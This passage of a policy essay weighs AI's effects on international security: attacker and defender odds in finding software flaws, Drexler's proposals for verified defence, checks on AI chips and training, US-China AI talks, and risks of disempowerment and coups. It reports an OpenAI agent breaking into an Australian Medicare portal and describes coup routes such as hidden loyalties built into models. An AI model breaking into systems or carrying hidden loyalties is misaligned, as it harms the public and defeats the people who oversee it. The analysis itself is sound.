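| Each side's chance of finding a given flaw | Average number of flaws only the attacker finds | Chance that the attacker has at least one |
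|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 63% |
| 10% | 9 | 99.99% |
| 50% | 25 | Almost 100% |
| 90% | 9 | 99.99% |
| 99% | 1 | 63% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 10% |

As both sides get better at finding flaws, the attacker benefits until each side finds half of them, and after that the defender benefits. But an attacker may need only one flaw, so the defender is fairly safe only when both sides find almost all of them. The defender must also install the fixes. If it installed only 90 per cent of them, the attacker could still use about ten of every hundred flaws, however thorough the search became.

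Attacks in autumn 2026 suggest that defenders' main difficulty is carrying out measures they already know about. On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models. The agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not novel, and that good security practice would prevent nearly all it had seen.

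Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring (Nippon.com, 2026, *Double Trouble*). Many of these breaches probably involved AI, though the count does not show how many.

The Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026) that organisations were racing to patch flaws that AI had found, and that the patching could itself cause failures. The US director of national intelligence blamed such patching for an outage at the National Security Agency. A few months of attacks cannot show whether attackers or defenders will have the advantage in the long run, but they suggest that defenders can fall behind even when they know what to do.

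### The order in which defences would arrive

Drexler's proposal for reliable defence has five steps. In AI Prospects, he argues that each step depends on the ones before it, so their order is predictable even though their dates are not.

The first step is provably secure software, which AI would write together with mathematical proofs that it meets its specifications. A computer can check such a proof, so nobody has to trust the AI that wrote it. Drexler expected this to come early because AI was improving quickly at coding and proving theorems, and it has since become far better at both. But a proof covers only what the specification mentions, so a program that provably never reveals a password may still leak it if someone has tampered with the chip it runs on.

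Trustworthy software would make it possible for states to reveal agreed facts to a rival while keeping other information secret, an arrangement called structured transparency. *Security without dystopia* (Drexler, 2024) describes tools for this, including automatic redaction, limits on how often an inspector may ask questions, filters on what the questions can be about, and AI that searches for agreed warning signs. For example, cameras in a missile factory could send footage to a program that both governments had examined. The program would report whether any missile above a certain size had left the building, then delete the footage.

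The limits on questions matter because answers that are harmless individually can together reveal a secret. If a mobile launcher could be in any of a million places, 20 yes-or-no questions are enough to find it, since each answer can rule out half the remaining places. An inspector who could ask unlimited questions about launchers would soon have a list of targets. Drexler accepts that some facts should stay hidden, because uncertainty can discourage an attack.

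Greater productive capacity comes third, because manufacturing systems are harder to develop than software or sensors. The fourth step is designing, deploying and adapting new kinds of systems on a large scale, which requires that capacity. Drexler puts the mass deployment of verified defences last because it depends on all the earlier steps. He argues that faster AI progress could shorten the sequence without changing its order.

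The order is also dangerous because a state planning an attack would need the factories but not the verification. Mass-produced weapons could therefore arrive before mass-produced defences that rivals trust.

### Why agreed numbers might matter more than technology

Drexler calls the idea of "defense-dominant technologies" misleading because it assumes that states deploy offensive and defensive weapons on roughly the same scale. If two states agreed to have few offensive weapons and a huge number of defensive ones, even mediocre defences might be enough.

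Suppose a state has 10,000 interceptors against conventional missiles, each with a 5 per cent chance of hitting its target. If it can divide them evenly among the incoming missiles, the success of its defence depends heavily on how many missiles there are.

| Missiles attacking | Interceptors per missile | Missiles that get through, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0.6 |
| 110 | 91 | 1 |
| 200 | 50 | 15 |
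| 1,000 | 10 | 599 |

With 1,000 missiles attacking, doubling each interceptor's chance of a hit would reduce the number that get through from 599 to 349. An agreement that cut the attacking force to 100 would reduce that number to less than one. Hiding ten missiles would hardly change the result, so inspectors would need to find only large violations, which is much easier than finding every missile.

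This result is weaker when the interceptors must protect many cities. If the state spread its 10,000 interceptors evenly over 50 cities and none could reach a neighbouring city, each city would have 200. An attacker that fired all 100 missiles at one city would face only two interceptors per missile, and about 90 missiles would get through. To give every city the protection in the table's first row, the state would need 500,000 interceptors. No country could build that many today, so Drexler's proposal depends on a great expansion of implementation capacity.

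The same capacity would make it easier to break the agreement. A country whose factories could produce half a million interceptors in a year could perhaps build 900 extra missiles in a few days. Inspectors would have to notice before the country finished, and the other side would need time to respond.

### The late pivot and coercive cooperation

Drexler considers it unrealistic to ask governments to stop competing, so his "late pivot" to verified defence would let them continue for now. His scenario begins with studies of defensive systems and unofficial talks between experts from rival countries. As AI makes the future harder to predict, officials look for alternatives and find that plans already exist. Negotiations follow, and the factories, laboratories and agencies that served the arms race start to build defences and verification systems.

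This is more realistic than a demand for disarmament because leaders would not have to endorse the plans until they needed them, and because arms companies and intelligence agencies would have more work and so less reason to resist. But Drexler wants the pivot "late in the game, but before a crisis", and does not explain how a government would recognise that moment. Its rivals may see no need for change if it moves too early, and if it waits too long, one side may be confident of winning or the other desperate enough to strike.

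One government might also see the value of verified defence before its rival did. Drexler's answer to this is "coercive cooperation", which means pressuring a rival into an arrangement that benefits both, instead of extracting concessions. He illustrates the choice with invented payoffs, listing A's first.

| | B seeks defence | B seeks dominance |
|---|---|---|
| A seeks defence | 95, 95 | −100, 100 |
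| A seeks dominance | 100, −100 | Unknown: each might gain or lose 100 |

In *Coercive Cooperation*, Drexler argues that informed, rational states with confidence in each other would both choose defence. He thinks states don't choose it because they assume it is technically impossible. But his own numbers suggest that both sides could still race even if they knew defence worked. If B seeks defence, A gains 5 by seeking dominance instead. If B seeks dominance, A would probably rather gamble on the race than accept a certain loss of 100. The same is true for B, so this is a prisoner's dilemma, like the simplest of Root's games.

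Verification could change that. Suppose that both sides return to the race if one catches the other cheating in time, and that the race is worth 0 on average. If the chance of catching a cheat is *v*, cheating is worth 100(1 − *v*). Honesty is worth 95, so cheating is the better choice only if *v* is below 5 per cent. On these numbers, even poor inspection would strongly deter cheating.

But Drexler admits that the small difference between 95 and 100 reflects only material welfare and may undervalue "the joys of crushing an adversary". A government that valued dominance at 200 would cheat unless the chance of detection was above 52.5 per cent. How reliable a treaty's inspections must be therefore depends on how much the signatories value dominance.

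Drexler describes the pressure using a distinction from the economist Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). A warning states what the speaker would do anyway. "If you invade us, we will fight" is a warning, because any state would defend itself. A threat promises a punishment that the speaker might later prefer not to carry out. "If you attack our ally, we will use nuclear weapons" is a threat, and a rival may doubt it because carrying it out could be suicidal.

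Drexler prefers warnings to threats, because one state can truthfully tell another that an arms race endangers them both. He does not rule out threats, though he calls their side effects potentially toxic. He also argues that if the other state understood that mutual security was feasible and still refused it, the first could take the refusal as a sign of hostility and arm faster.

B, however, might see a rival building weapons and describing them as a natural consequence of B's own choices. Drexler writes in the same essay that seeking deterrence has become "indistinguishable from pursuit of offensive superiority" in practice, so B would have good reason to suspect that A was seeking superiority. Coercive cooperation is likely to work only if A can show B some restraint before the verification system exists.

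### Shields, software updates and secret projects

Some defences are threatening in themselves. Even a weak missile shield can look like preparation for a first strike, since it might stop the few missiles the rival had left to retaliate with. Drexler replies that rivals would deploy defences together and rely less on deterrence, which he calls fragile. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, he suggests that verification may not be strictly necessary, since deterrence has kept the nuclear peace without a defensive transformation. But he does not say which nuclear weapons each state would keep, or when it would give up the rest. A country that gave up secure retaliation before its defences worked would have neither a reliable deterrent nor a working defence.

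Software could turn defensive machines into offensive ones. An interceptor with only enough fuel to fly 30 kilometres cannot attack a capital 500 kilometres away, whatever program it runs, and an inspector can measure its fuel tank. A long-range patrol drone may need only a software update to make such an attack. Drexler writes of "precisely constrained weapon systems", and physical limits would fit that description well. Software limits are harder to guarantee, because the owner can replace even a program that is proven secure against intruders. Two governments could build machines that accept an update only if both approve it, but each could then block updates to the other's defences during a war, which generals would not want. Drexler does not address this problem in detail.

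The transition could be more dangerous than either the race or the final arrangement. If A finished its shield six months before B, A could attack during those months while protected, and B would face the commitment problem. Drexler replies that the change should happen in steps that each reduce risk, with AI helping to plan them. For example, the two sides could deploy a tenth of their defences at a time and wait for inspectors to check each step. This would limit how far either side could get ahead, but it would take time, and Drexler expects the pivot to happen when governments feel they have little time. He has not published a schedule that resolves this problem.

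On secret projects, Drexler offers what he calls a simple truism: "Advanced AI resources, properly positioned, can thwart anything." His example is a system that monitors gene synthesis everywhere and intervenes before anyone can make an engineered pathogen. But AI is "properly positioned" to stop a hidden laboratory only if someone has already given it access to the laboratory's suppliers, machines or communications. Drexler acknowledges that intervention on this scale suggests "dystopian prospects", and he regards control over such power as part of a larger problem of government.

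A large surplus of interceptors would make a small secret stock of missiles unimportant, but it would not help against a new pathogen or an unexpected weapon. For those, Drexler relies on continued adaptation after the pivot. A state that could design and deploy a countermeasure within days might survive a surprise that unfolded over weeks, but the countermeasure would come too late against one that did its damage in an hour.

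Finally, each side must trust the equipment that checks whether the other is keeping its promises. Drexler writes that "confidence can be bootstrapped from an imperfect base", and suggests that AI systems with different biases can check one another. He does not explain how rivals would begin to build that confidence.

In one method from arms control, the host country supplies several identical instruments, and the inspectors choose at random which to use and which to take apart. If the host has tampered with five out of ten and the inspectors take apart three, they will miss the tampering about 8 per cent of the time. This assumes that they would recognise tampering when they saw it, which they might not in a chip with billions of transistors. Checks by different systems also help much less if all the systems contain chips from the same factory.

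### Checking limits on AI chips and training

Drexler mostly wants to verify weapons, but a treaty might also limit the AI systems themselves. Researchers have proposed ways to check where AI chips are and what they are doing.

A chip can show roughly where it is by answering a coded message from a server at a known location. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds or less means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. A smuggler can delay the reply but cannot speed it up. Reuters reported in *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* (2025) that Nvidia had built software to locate its chips, which customers could choose to install. The software helps honest customers prove where their chips are, but smugglers can choose not to install it.

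Inspectors who know where a chip is would still need to find out what it is doing. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips should occasionally save a record of the model they are training. The developer would declare how it had trained the model, and inspectors would repeat randomly chosen parts of the training to check that the results matched the records. If the developer had falsified 5 per cent of the parts, repeating 60 of them would expose it about 95 per cent of the time. The inspectors would need computers that both sides trusted to repeat the work without learning the developer's secrets. They would also need to know about all the chips, because repeating declared training would not detect an undeclared data centre.

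Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, combine six largely independent approaches to verification so that no single weakness is decisive. One uses security features inside the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower protections. They conclude that states could eventually verify rules on AI development that uses thousands of advanced chips, but many of the necessary technologies had not been built or tested against determined cheats.

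Better algorithms weaken any rule that limits the number of chips. If they cut the computation needed for a given ability by two-thirds every year, then after three years 100,000 chips could do what once took 2.7 million. A limit that had seemed strict would then allow far more powerful models. Inspectors would have to keep lowering the limit, and a secret algorithm could make it obsolete without their knowledge. A limit on interceptors or missiles is easier to verify, because a rival's mathematical discovery does not multiply the number of weapons it has.

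Diplomacy is well behind this research. In 2026 American and Chinese officials discussed testing models and reporting incidents, but the agreement they announced in September did not provide for inspections of chips or training. Kyle Chan of Brookings thinks cooperation could start with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, but warns that distrust could hold it back, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

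### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The US and Chinese governments held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, during trade talks in the United States, according to China's commerce ministry (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). After Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington later that month, both governments announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which differ only in a few details.

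| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |

The White House announced that the United States and China had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The Chinese text does not use the term. This probably matters little in practice as long as both governments mean AI in general, but a treaty would need a shared definition.

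The incident channel has larger gaps. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expects each government to alert the other quickly to a serious incident involving its models. EconoTimes reported that, as of 17 November, public statements did not explain who would staff the channel, which incidents would count or what should happen after an alert. Christopher LaRoche warned in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria, one country might mistake a technical accident for an attack.

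In China, Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天) raised similar questions in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary on what the November AI talks with the United States should cover. It argued that the two countries must first agree on what counts as a major risk. It also called for more countries to have a say, and for rules on which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what happens if a government fails to report.

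A government can tell other states about an AI incident only if it knows about the incident itself. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian Medicare data portal, but the Australian government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). A hotline between the US and Australian governments could have shortened that delay only if OpenAI had first told the US government.

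On 10 November Bessent said that the Shenzhen meeting between Trump and Xi later that month would advance the dialogue. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. The leaders met on 19 November. They agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI and discussed superintelligence without defining it, according to a summary by the news aggregator BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

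It is unclear whether the promised November exchange took place. The governments had not announced a date by 17 November, and on 24 November the Caixin (财新网) article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described it as due that month. Neither government appears to have confirmed a separate session since then. They may count the leaders' conversation in Shenzhen as the exchange, but they have not said so publicly.

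The most specific result from Shenzhen concerns the military use of AI. Bessent said on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed that a person must take part in every military decision made by AI, and that AI must not carry out major military actions autonomously. In the same interview he described a narrower rule, that no major military operation should start without human involvement (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). An earlier understanding between Xi and President Biden, in November 2024, covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

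If the rule covered every military decision, as in one of Bessent's versions, it would forbid automatic interceptors that must react within seconds, including many of those in Drexler's proposal. If it covered only the start of a major operation, as in his other version, one officer could approve a campaign in which machines then chose thousands of targets a day. Neither version defines "major" or specifies how much a human must know or do to count as involved. Udinmwen (2026) reported on 28 November, in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

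Checking compliance would be difficult under either version. Satellite images can show how many launchers a state has, but not whether a person or a program chose their targets. Structured transparency might help if both sides kept tamper-proof records of who approved each strike. But a government would be reluctant to show a rival its targeting records, and even if it did, it could produce a human signature for a decision that a machine had made.

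## What states would still want

A treaty can limit what governments do to one another without changing what they want. A government that still wants a rival's land or submission will look for ways around the treaty. Drexler expects national interests to shift once AI brings abundance, but this is more plausible for some goals than for others.

### Eight goals

| Goal | Likely effect of abundance and automation | Main reason |
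|---|---|---|
| Prosperity | Satisfied, for whoever receives the output | A country can grow rich without taking anything from others |
| Resources | Mostly satisfied, but intensified for energy and the land to collect it | Better technology saves materials, while machines need power |
| Population | Weakened | Machines can replace workers and soldiers |
| Territory | Mostly untouched | Governments value particular places for their history or position |
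| Security | Untouched | Rivals gain new weapons too |
| Status | Untouched or intensified | Only one country can come first |
| Survival of the regime | Intensified | Rulers gain new tools of control and face new rivals at home |
| Spread of a creed | Intensified | Persuasion becomes cheap, and a movement can always want more converts |

A much larger economy could run short of energy. People now use about 20 terawatts (trillion watts). If an economy a thousand times larger used only a hundred times as much energy, it would need 2,000 terawatts. Sunlight reaches the world's land at an average rate of roughly 27,000 terawatts, so solar panels that captured a fifth of it would have to cover more than a third of all land. Nuclear fusion or solar collectors in space could relieve the shortage. Until then, empty, sunny land would become more valuable, and countries with a lot of it would have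 more reason to defend it.

Governments have long wanted more people, and have paid for births, recruited migrants and conquered provinces to get them. A state with machine workers would gain little from the labour of five million annexed people. That would remove one motive for conquest and one reason to treat the conquered well, but nationalists would still want to rule people who share their language or faith.

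Automation could make occupied land easier to hold. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, points out that a lack of military capacity was not why the United States failed to impose its preferred governments on Afghanistan and Iraq, and he expects political resistance to frustrate an occupier with AGI as well. But part of the difficulty in such wars is the number of troops they require. Military planners have often assumed that an occupier needs about 20 soldiers or police for every 1,000 inhabitants, or 800,000 for a country of 40 million. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) cites a rough estimate that running a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour and that mass production could bring this below $1. At $1, a force of 800,000 robots on duty round the clock would cost about $7 billion a year. No robot can do this work yet. An occupier that could afford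 such a force might not care that it would not persuade anyone to accept the government it imposed.

It is also doubtful that AI would help many states spread their creeds. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) lists control over the world's information among five ways in which AGI could shift power between the United States and China. Weisiger replies that even a perfectly worded message cannot persuade people to act against their core interests, and that people who suspect AI propaganda may become more nationalist. Rival movements could also use AI to argue their side. By making persuasive messages easier to produce, AI could therefore encourage more governments to try to convert foreigners without making many of them succeed.

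### What three schools of thought predict

Realists expect fear and rivalry to continue in any world without an authority above states. Kenneth Waltz, in *Theory of International Politics* (1979), compared states to firms in a market, which must look after themselves or fail. He expected states to seek enough power to be safe, and to ally against any state that had too much. John Mearsheimer, in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001), argues instead that great powers seek as much power as they can get, because every state has some ability to attack and none can be sure what the others intend.

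Neither theory depends on scarcity, so abundance alone does not weaken them, but the radical case would affect their other premises. Mearsheimer assumes that states can attack one another, and reliable, verified defences would reduce that ability. Inspections would reduce uncertainty about what a state has built, but not about what its next leader will want. If one state gained a decisive strategic advantage, it would become an authority above the others, and realism would no longer apply.

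Liberals in international relations put more trust in trade and institutions. Richard Rosecrance argued in *The Rise of the Trading State* (1986) that countries such as Japan and West Germany had found trade a better way to get rich than conquest. Robert Keohane accepted in *After Hegemony* (1984) that states are selfish, but argued that institutions help them cooperate by spreading information, exposing cheating and making future agreements depend on whether states keep current ones.

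Rosecrance's argument is the more vulnerable of the two, because it depends on countries needing one another's products. A country whose machines could make anything would still gain by importing whatever others made relatively cheaply. But machines and designs are easy to copy, so cost differences between countries might shrink until only those due to geography remained. If trade then made a country 2 per cent richer instead of 20 per cent, a war that stopped it would cost the country a tenth as much in lost trade. Before that, interdependence could grow for some years, while every country that wants advanced chips relies on the same few suppliers.

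AI could strengthen the international institutions Keohane describes by making it easier to detect when states cheat. But as in Root's games, these institutions would fail if one side expected a wonder weapon to end the bargaining.

Constructivists hold that what states want depends on how they understand themselves and each other. Americans, for example, feared Soviet missiles more than British ones, although either could have destroyed an American city. Alexander Wendt argued in *Anarchy is what states make of it* (1992) that the lack of a central authority does not force states into competitive power politics. He saw power politics as an institution that states had created through how they treated one another.

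Wendt's best example is Mikhail Gorbachev, whose government gave up control of the eastern European countries that earlier Soviet leaders had sent tanks to keep. A great power abandoned an important goal within a few years, even though its nuclear arsenal was intact. Realists answer that a failing economy left Gorbachev no choice. Both explanations are plausible, but the realist one does not apply to a world in which AI makes every great power richer.

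In the title of his reply to Wendt, Fiammenghi (2018) calls Wendt's claim *true in a trivial sense; otherwise, wrong*. He accepts that states' identities can change but denies that shared normative beliefs bind states together in the way Wendt claims. Time is a further problem for constructivists in the radical case. France and Germany fought three wars between 1870 and 1945 and then took decades to become close partners. If AI shifted the balance of power within three years, governments would still have their old suspicions.

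Some scholars doubt that any of these theories needs revision. *The Path of Most Resistance* (Dumbacher, 2025) describes AGI as an addition to the existing security landscape that will probably follow the path of earlier innovations that were not themselves weapons. That seems reasonable as long as states remain the same kind of organisation. But AI could change whom a government must satisfy at home, which partly determines what it wants from other countries.

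### Rulers who no longer need their people

In *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990), the sociologist Charles Tilly described how European rulers came to depend on their subjects. Kings needed soldiers and money to win wars. Their subjects hid grain, dodged conscription and rebelled, so the kings had to bargain. Over several centuries rulers conceded parliaments, courts, pensions and votes in return for taxes and military service, though few had meant to create a state that served its citizens.

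*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI could undo this bargain without anyone planning it. The paper examines three of the ties between a state and its people.

- If AI produces most of the output, the government collects most of its tax from AI companies' profits and has less reason to educate workers or keep them healthy.
- Soldiers and police can refuse an order, or stand aside while a crowd removes the government. Machines that do their work may not, and AI surveillance can stop a protest before it starts.
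- Officials and judges now apply the law with human discretion. If AI drafts and interprets it, citizens may find the law too complex to use or challenge.

Much of the pressure to automate government decisions comes from competition between states. A government that kept people in every decision might fall behind a rival that did not, so it would automate for the sake of national security. People could end up rich and well governed but unable to change anything important or, in a worse outcome, struggling to meet basic needs in a wealthy economy. Kulveit and colleagues write that nobody has a "concrete plausible plan" to stop this loss of human influence, and that making each AI system do what its designers intend would not be enough.

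*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion by comparing AI to oil. Economists call the poor growth and high poverty common in countries rich in natural resources the "resource curse". One cause is that a government paid by oil companies does not need a productive population. Drago and Laine expect AI to put every government in the same position. Parents may still want human teachers, for example, but a state that gained nothing from educated workers would have little reason to pay for schools. Corporate taxes provided 11.5 per cent of the average rich country's government revenue in 2022. A rise in that share towards the figure of about 75 per cent that Saudi Arabia gets from oil would be an early sign of the curse.

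According to research by McInnes and colleagues on ancient armies, bronze was so scarce that only a small elite could afford bronze weapons, and that elite ruled. Iron was plentiful enough to arm much of the population, and power spread more widely. Military robots could reverse that change if a few people controlled them all.

This loss of dependence could also be sudden. Even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom may refuse to cooperate. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe three ways a small group could use AI to do without them. A head of state could insist that military and government AI obey the leader personally. The head of an AI company could build hidden loyalties into its models, which would pass them on to the models they helped to build. Or a few people could keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it to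 plan, hack and design weapons. The group might not need to control the whole army, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other units stayed out.

A state that needed its people less might also go to war more readily. Governments fear casualties because the families of the dead vote or protest. Experts interviewed by Pruet and colleagues warned that AI could make war politically easier and make "riskless warfare" seem normal. If that happened, a country's security would depend even more on what other countries' rulers wanted.

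### What might keep the bargain in place

Elections are the most obvious safeguard. Pensioners no longer work or fight, yet democracies spend large sums on them, in part because they vote. Votes can protect people the economy does not need. But pensioners have working relatives who expect to grow old themselves, and they live in states that still rely on human soldiers and officials. Nobody has tested whether votes would protect a whole population with no other leverage.

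AI could make law stronger or weaker. Forethought expects pressure to make AI systems obey the law, and a machine that always refused illegal orders might resist a coup better than a frightened conscript. But people could specify that obedience badly. In one of the report's scenarios, a government hurriedly buys robot soldiers that must follow both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first. The report recommends that no single person should direct enough military AI to stage a coup, and that armed forces should buy their AI from several suppliers.

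Ownership would give people an income that did not depend on work. Norway has saved its oil revenue in a fund worth over $1.7 trillion, more than $300,000 for each inhabitant. Paying out 3 per cent a year would give each person about $9,000, which is too little to live on in Norway, though a fund that held shares in a fast-growing AI economy might soon pay far more. Kulveit and colleagues object that people can live on such payments and still lose influence over the economy. Shareholders also rely on courts and police to enforce their claims, so ownership cannot replace political power.

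Oil-rich countries give some evidence about all three safeguards. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those with fairly strong democracies beforehand did not. Norway, for example, had been a stable democracy for decades before it found oil.

Autocracies have also differed in how much they share resource wealth. Oman and Equatorial Guinea earned similar resource revenue per person, a little over $8,000 a year between 1995 and 2014, and each had kept the same ruler since the 1970s. Child mortality in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality was still 109 per thousand in 2010. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog attribute such differences to the threat of revolt, which made some rulers share the money.

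Drago and Laine accept these cases but expect AI to be harder to resist than oil. Oil runs out, so its owners have reason to develop other industries, and even Equatorial Guinea needs human guards. An autocrat with surveillance and drones would have less to fear from a revolt. The evidence is therefore more encouraging for established democracies than for people who already live under autocrats. Even for democracies it is only a partial guide, because no oil state has been able to do without people.

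Rapid growth would also weaken the argument about incentives. Suppose a country produces $80,000 per person and spends $20,000 of that on services and payments to its people. If output doubled every year and spending stayed the same, the share of output spent on people would fall from 25 per cent to less than 1 per cent in five years. A rival would then gain almost nothing by abandoning its own people. The dangerous period would come earlier, when many wages had fallen but output had not yet risen far. Growth would do less to protect people's access to land and energy, because AI systems might outbid them for both.

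*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) notes that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume technological progress continues without interruption. People who were losing their jobs might interrupt it while most soldiers and officials were still human. Whether they did would depend on how soon they noticed what was happening, which would be harder to see if the economy were growing and public services were improving.

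### Companies and the governments above them

Private companies build the leading American models, although most of this discussion treats the state as their owner. Pruet and colleagues, writing at OpenAI, compare the technical knowledge that governments need from AI laboratories to what nuclear scientists supplied in the Cold War. But nuclear scientists mostly worked for governments, while an AI company can choose its customers and negotiate terms.

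A dispute between the US government and Anthropic tested how far a company can do this. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and that in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow every lawful use. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It considered Claude too unreliable for autonomous warfare, and thought existing law had not anticipated the surveillance that AI made possible. These limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see directly how the military used the model.

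On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk and cut it off from the government and its contractors, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Together, the threats implied that Anthropic was both a danger to national security and essential to it. The company refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it.

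The courts have since divided. In August the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its criticism. It noted that officials had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model and were still discussing how to use the company's newer model, Mythos. In September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation made under a different law (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse work the military considered authorised. The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defence work.

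The same appeals court had earlier refused to suspend that designation. According to the technology news site MeriTalk, it weighed a limited financial loss to one company against having judges manage how the military obtains AI during a war. Anthropic could refuse even a very powerful customer, but it could not decide how that customer fought. Hegseth told the company's representatives that the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns.

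Buying from several suppliers prevents any one company from controlling an army's AI, but it also lets a government drop any supplier that insists on limits. This complicates Forethought's advice that companies write limits meant to prevent a coup into their government contracts.

If one company were far ahead of the rest, its refusal to cooperate with the government would matter more, but the government would also have a stronger motive to take it over. Data centres are large, immobile and dependent on the electricity grid, so a government can find and seize them. A company would probably displace the state as the main actor only if it controlled armed force as well as AI models, or if officials could no longer govern without it. Governments could create that dependence themselves by automating their administration.

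### States without leading AI

Most countries have no leading AI company. Their position depends partly on whether computing power becomes a decisive national resource, which Pruet and colleagues list among the main unanswered technical questions. Free models would be of limited help, because a country can run only as many copies of a model as its chips allow. Pruet and colleagues estimate that the United States has more than five million chips dedicated to AI, so a country with 50,000 similar chips could run the same model but only about a hundredth as many copies. It could rent more computing power abroad, but the supplier's government might cut off access in a dispute.

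Such states would keep some bargaining power. The Netherlands has ASML's lithography machines, and others have minerals, cheap energy or land for data centres. Advanced AI threatens some of these advantages more than others, since it might help a leading state design its own lithography machine but could not give it Chile's copper. Small nuclear powers could still deter an attack on their core interests. Other countries could make themselves hard to occupy, at least until robots made occupation easy.

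Competition between the leaders also helps smaller countries. CNAS advises Washington to offer other countries AGI that is compatible with democracy and to avoid unnecessary limits on their choices. This advice suits a state that has to attract customers. During the Cold War, Egypt used offers from both sides to finance its development. With only one leader, a smaller country could no longer threaten to go elsewhere.

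Canada has studied these possibilities as a middle power, a state with some international influence but less than a great power. In March 2025, the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, and the office that supports the prime minister and cabinet brought together about 30 officials, researchers and industry representatives. *AI National Security Scenarios* (Cass-Beggs and da Mota, 2026) describes five scenarios for 2030 that the group considered.

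| Scenario | AI in 2030 | Main danger | Proposed response |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Stall | Close to today's level, and easier to control | Misuse | Promote adoption and strengthen cyber defences |
| Precarious Precipice | Advanced, but short of AGI | Gradual disempowerment | Manage disruption and coordinate regulation |
| Hypercompetition | Two or more controllable superintelligences | Very fast, automated war | Cooperate to reduce the risk of conflict |
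| Hyperpower | One controllable superintelligence | Global tyranny | Cooperate so that it serves humanity |
| Rogue ASI | One or more uncontrollable superintelligences | Threat to human existence | Cooperate to prevent its development |

A middle power could do much of the work for the first two scenarios at home. It would have to adopt AI fast enough to avoid decline, but not so much that people lost control of decisions. The proposed responses to the other three scenarios require the leading powers to agree. Cass-Beggs and da Mota acknowledge that avoiding the worst risks will probably take cooperation between all governments with authority over the most advanced AI companies. If those governments refuse, Cass-Beggs and da Mota want the others to prepare agreements that the leading powers could join later.

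The 1997 treaty against landmines, which Canada championed, is a discouraging precedent for a treaty on superintelligence. The United States, Russia and China never joined, and by early 2026 several members near Russia had left because they feared an attack. A superintelligence treaty would do even less if the states building the technology stayed out. Middle powers may get more by attaching conditions to what the leading states still need from them, such as chipmaking equipment, energy and sites for data centres. They have a reason to do so before AI makes some of those things replaceable.

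## Why governments keep the familiar picture

Strategists have told governments once before that a new technology had changed the purpose of military power. In *The Absolute Weapon* (1946), Bernard Brodie wrote that the American military had until then existed to win wars, but that "from now on its chief purpose must be to avert them." The United States then had a handful of atomic bombs, and no other country had any. How governments responded over the next four decades is the best historical evidence on whether they would change their strategic thinking in response to AI.

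### What nuclear weapons changed

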